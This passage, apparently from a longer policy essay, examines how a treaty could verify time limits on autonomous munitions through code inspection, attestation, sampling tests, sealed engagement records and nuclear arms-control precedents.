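Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one could be as simple as changing a software setting. The two physicists, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics, considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

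A timeout is even harder to detect than an autonomous mode, because changing it from 60 to 3,600 seconds alters one stored number and leaves the wings, camera, battery and warhead the same. Governments keep the surrounding code secret because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognises its targets could learn how to hide from it. Civilian drones use similar navigation and tracking software, so finding it in a factory does not prove that the factory makes weapons.

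Gubrud and Altmann expected that a state breaking a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons could not rely on them without extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal. This reasoning applies less well to a limit on duration. If a munition is already allowed to search for one minute, a longer search needs no new development programme, and a trial flight of an hour looks like any other endurance test.

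Most research on verifying AI agreements since 2024 concerns the development of very large AI models, and only part of it applies to weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, predicts that monitoring large data centres will be straightforward because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. Munitions are harder to locate because they can fit in the back of a van.

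*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors check using physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. AI has no equivalent, because methods for explaining what a neural network does are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. A timeout is easier to check than a neural network in one respect, because any competent engineer who saw its code could understand it. But an inspector would need to get access to the code, and then to know that the same code is still in the weapon a month later.

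### Reading the code and recognising it again

Inspectors learn the most by reading the weapon's code. They can see that the timer exists, when it starts, what maximum it accepts and what happens when it expires. Reading the code also reveals the most about the weapon's design, unless the owner has put the limits in a separate small program. Inspectors could then read that program, and check its connection to the trigger, without seeing how the weapon recognises targets.

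The inspection covers only the version that the inspectors read. They can recognise that version later by its cryptographic fingerprint, or "hash", a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint. Inspectors who have read the timer program once can therefore compare fingerprints on later visits. Without that first reading, a matching fingerprint shows only that the software has not changed, and it may never have had a timer.

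Remote attestation lets inspectors make the comparison at a distance. They send the weapon a random number, and a protected chip inside calculates the fingerprint of the installed software and signs it together with that number. Including the random number prevents the weapon from sending an answer recorded earlier. Both sides have to trust the chip, which is difficult if one of them made it.

A fingerprint can cover the maximum that the software accepts, because that maximum stays the same from one mission to the next. It cannot cover the timeout for a particular strike, because the crew sets the remaining time, such as the 78 s in the desert example, at launch. It also cannot cover a geofence, which the crew draws for each mission. An agreement could therefore use attestation to check the approved maximum, but it would need records to check what the crew set.

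Attestation also covers only one weapon at one moment. It reveals nothing about weapons the owner has not presented, or about whether the drone's satellite receiver reports the right position.

Some newer methods could prove mathematically that a particular program produced a particular output, but they are slow for large programs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a team that needed 803 seconds of computing to prove a single calculation by a language model, Llama-13B. A timer is a much smaller program, so computing time would matter much less. The difficult part would be showing that the program in the proof is the one connected to the trigger.

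*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a US national laboratory develop hardware for monitoring AI agreements in real time and study how to adapt existing inspection methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often replace the ideal technical solutions, many of which are not yet feasible. Inspectors with access to a data centre can count and examine the chips, but to check a weapon's timeout they would have to see the weapon run.

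### Tests with foreign observers

A state could invite observers to watch a munition stop at its limit. The test shows that this unit enforced this limit on this day. If the observers choose the unit at random from a depot, the test is also evidence about the rest of the stock. If one munition in ten lacked the limit, a random sample of 29 would include at least one without it 95% of the time, whether the depot held 1,000 munitions or a million. If one in 100 lacked it, the observers would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

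The sheer number of small drones that factories make is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems. It is harder to persuade the owner to let foreigners pick freely from all its drones, and the sample gives no information about depots that the owner has not declared.

Observers can check a time limit without watching a flight. Engineers can put a drone without a warhead on a bench, start the timer and see whether the trigger still responds after 60 seconds. This reveals very little about the drone, whereas a live flight would also show its speed, its turning circle and how well its seeker works. Engineers can also test a geofence on a bench by feeding the software simulated positions, though this leaves out wind and poor reception.

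Both kinds of test show what the weapon can do, but not which setting a commander will later choose. If observers see a munition stop after 60 seconds and its software accepts any value up to six hours, they learn that the timer works but almost nothing about how an army will use it. An observed test should therefore include an attempt to set a value above the declared maximum.

### Sealed engagement records

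Because nobody can prove that software has no hidden option, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it. They intended this check for a ban on autonomous weapons that still allowed remotely controlled ones.

1. When an operator selects a target and orders the attack, the control console saves the video and data on the screen, the commands and the codes of the responsible operator and commander. It can also save a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
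2. A recording device on the console calculates a fingerprint of this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because everyone may know how its hardware and software work.
3. The console sends the fingerprint and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
4. The state keeps the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect only the fingerprints and times.
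5. After a suspicious strike, the organisation asks for the record. If the record no longer matches its fingerprint, somebody has altered it.

The proposal needs only a small change to cover a timeout. Gubrud and Altmann used the times of the order and the shot to show that the order came first, but the difference between the two times is also the delay. If the order was at 10:00:40 and the shot at 10:01:50, the delay was 70 s. An inspector could check the delay for every recorded strike against a declared maximum without opening any of the records.

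To check a geofence, investigators would have to open the record and find the boundary the crew set. They could then compare it with the place of impact, which the people who were attacked can measure themselves.

Gubrud and Altmann thought that a leak of the stored fingerprints would reveal no useful intelligence, only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the fingerprints, but the times would show an enemy when and how often a state had fired. The organisation could reduce the problem by collecting the times weeks later.

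The seal proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but it doesn't prove that the record was accurate. If the commander relied on a traffic count for the wrong town, the record contains the wrong figure, though investigators can at least see that he used it.

Weapons that work without a link are harder to cover. In the original design, the console sends the identifier to the weapon immediately after the order, and the identifier's arrival also shows that the console and weapon were in contact. A munition that searches an area on its own may find its target minutes after the last contact. Its glass box could still record the time of firing, but the warhead destroys the box when it explodes. Unless the munition can transmit the time of firing or another drone films the impact, investigators know when the interval began but need other evidence to establish when it ended.

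Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the risk of discovery should be a sufficient deterrent if routine inspections and national intelligence support it. That seems plausible for a state that expects to be questioned after a war, but less so for one that expects to win and refuse to answer.

### Limits that an inspector can measure

Some limits follow from the hardware, so an outsider can check them without seeing any code, as with the weight of a submunition under the cluster munitions treaty. For example, a drone that flies for 30 minutes at 100 km/h cannot strike anything more than 50 km from its launch point in still air, whatever its settings. If it is set to time out 60 seconds after launch, that distance falls to 1.7 km.

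The distance differs by a factor of 30, so the area within reach differs by a factor of 900. But a drone cannot search all of that area in one flight. If its sensor covers a strip 200 m wide, it searches at most 10 square kilometres in 30 minutes. The last two columns of the table give the expected number of similar parked vehicles in the area the drone searches, at the densities of the running example.

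| Limit | Farthest strike | Area within reach | Area searched | Similar vehicles, town | Similar vehicles, desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, 30 minutes | 50 km | 7,850 km² | 10 km² | 100 | 0.1 |
| Timeout, 60 seconds | 1.7 km | 8.7 km² | 0.33 km² | 3.3 | 0.003 |

In the desert, the battery and the narrow sensor alone keep the expected number of similar vehicles the drone would meet at 0.1, which earlier sections treated as acceptable. An outsider who had measured the battery and sensor could conclude that the drone was unlikely to meet one, even without trusting the timeout. In the town, the same drone would meet about 100, so avoiding them depends on the timeout, which the outsider cannot see. Even in the desert, the operator would have to answer for a strike anywhere within 7,850 square kilometres, an area too large for anyone to have checked in full.

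An inspector can estimate endurance from the battery. If the drone needs 200 watts to stay in the air, half an hour takes 100 watt-hours, which is about 0.4 kg of good lithium cells. The calculation should use the largest battery the drone can carry, not the one installed at the inspection. With 1.2 kg of cells, the drone could fly for roughly 90 minutes and reach 150 km, or a little less if the extra weight slows it down. A tailwind of 30 km/h adds 15 km to a half-hour flight.

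Flight time is also a poor limit for a weapon that can wait. Staying airborne takes 200 watts, but a sensor on the ground might need only 5, so the same small battery would last 20 hours. An inspector would have to calculate the waiting time separately for mines, waiting torpedoes, and drones that can land and watch a road.

Sensor range can be measured in a similar way, because the size of the lens or antenna limits a seeker's useful range. But better software can get more out of the same lens, so this limit loosens over the years.

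Self-destruct hardware comes closest to replacing a timeout. If a component destroys the munition after a fixed number of seconds, inspectors can take samples apart and test them, and no software setting can extend the time. But a component that burns for the desert's 118 s would be far too slow for the town, and a commander could not shorten it. It works best as a fixed maximum, combined with an adjustable timer.

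### Range limits in nuclear treaties

Nuclear arms control has used this kind of physical range limit. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. For a type of cruise missile not already listed in the treaty, Article VII defined range as the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel. This is the same calculation as for the drone, and it does not depend on which targets are programmed.

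The treaty also shows that a physical limit does not prevent disputes. Its regular inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of having a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range of more than 500 km, while Russia gave its range as 480 km. The United States left the treaty over this dispute in 2019. Still, experts could in principle have measured the missile's range, and satellites and radars could observe its flight tests, whereas a timeout would give them nothing comparable to observe.

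Other treaties combined limits with ways to check them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was verified with hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Its successor, New START, which entered into force in 2011, required the parties to exchange data on the numbers and locations of their missiles and bombers every six months and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Many arms control treaties also forbid each side from interfering with the other's means of observation, such as satellites.

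Data exchange is the arms control measure that states could most easily adapt to autonomous weapons. For each type of munition, they could declare the endurance, speed, longest search time, number of strikes allowed without new authorisation, and fingerprint of the program that enforces the limits. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe applied similar measures to tanks and artillery, so the method is not restricted to nuclear weapons. But a drone's software, unlike a tank or a missile silo, can change overnight. States would have to renew the declaration with each update, and an army at war may update its drones every week.

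### What the Geneva texts provide

The December 2025 text left all checking to the state that owns the weapon. Under it, states "should" conduct legal reviews and tests, and "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. The text encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. No clause gave one state the right to inspect another's weapons or see its records.

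The September 2026 report does not seem to have changed this. According to the United Nations transcript, when Ambassador In den Bosch presented it to the preparatory meeting, he listed its main elements, including measures on risk and accountability, but mentioned neither inspection nor verification. Several changes during the last week moved away from both. On 3 September, another United Nations transcript shows, he told delegates that one paragraph, probably the one on internal investigations, now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He also said he had adjusted the wording on legal reviews because states have different obligations.

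He also removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, which Austria and Brazil regretted. It was probably the December provision against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Without such a rule, inspectors would have nothing to enforce in factories or depots, and checks would have to concentrate on how armies use the weapons. Engagement records would then matter more, but Human Rights Watch reported that the final text also lost its reference to traceability.

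In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann assumed that parties to a treaty would accept on-site inspections and share some data if the information was strictly limited. But before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets" (United Nations transcript). A fingerprint or a glass box might be compatible with this position, since neither discloses code. However, the fingerprint depends on a first reading of the code, which would not be compatible.

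The experts' new mandate, as officials have described it, does not prevent them from adding a technical annex on verification. But any one of the convention's 128 parties could block the annex, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### Confidence-building without verification

If inspection is not feasible, states can still make their conduct more visible by publishing their directives, explaining how they review weapons, declaring the longest time a type of munition may search, and inviting observers to exercises. Such confidence-building measures depend on what each state chooses to show.

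There is a reasonable case for stopping there. Gubrud and Altmann, who wanted much more, noted that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect and blinding lasers, although these bans have no compliance measures. Campaign groups can do some of the checking, as they do for landmines and cluster munitions. States also have an interest of their own in time limits, because a munition that searches for too long may attack their own troops. A government that wants its commanders to keep control has less reason to cheat on a timeout than on a ban that takes away a useful weapon. Demanding inspections could also drive away the states whose weapons matter most.

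However, the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that states have notoriously violated it. The bullets and lasers are also weaker precedents than they look, because those weapons offered armies fairly little, whereas a munition that keeps searching after its link has failed is valuable in a war like the one between Russia and Ukraine. A doctor can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet or a laser, but a crater doesn't show how long the munition searched before it struck.

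A right to inspect does not ensure that anyone checks the limits either. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a party to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has ever conducted one. An unused right may still deter violations, but its record gives no evidence of how well it works.

Declared limits are worth more than other voluntary measures because outsiders can sometimes disprove them. Suppose a state declares that its 100 km/h munition never strikes more than 60 seconds after launch. If videos place the launch and the impact 20 km apart, the munition flew for about 12 minutes, and the declaration was false. Outsiders can show this without an inspection, but they have to know where the launch took place. The state would also have to declare when the clock starts. Otherwise it could reply that the 60 seconds covered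 only the search, not the flight to the area.

This catches only gross violations. If the munition struck after 80 seconds instead of 60, it would have flown about 560 m too far, but outsiders could rarely establish the launch point and flight path well enough to prove it. In the town, where a moving vehicle's position is out of date after 2.4 seconds, a violation far too small for outsiders to detect could still matter a great deal.
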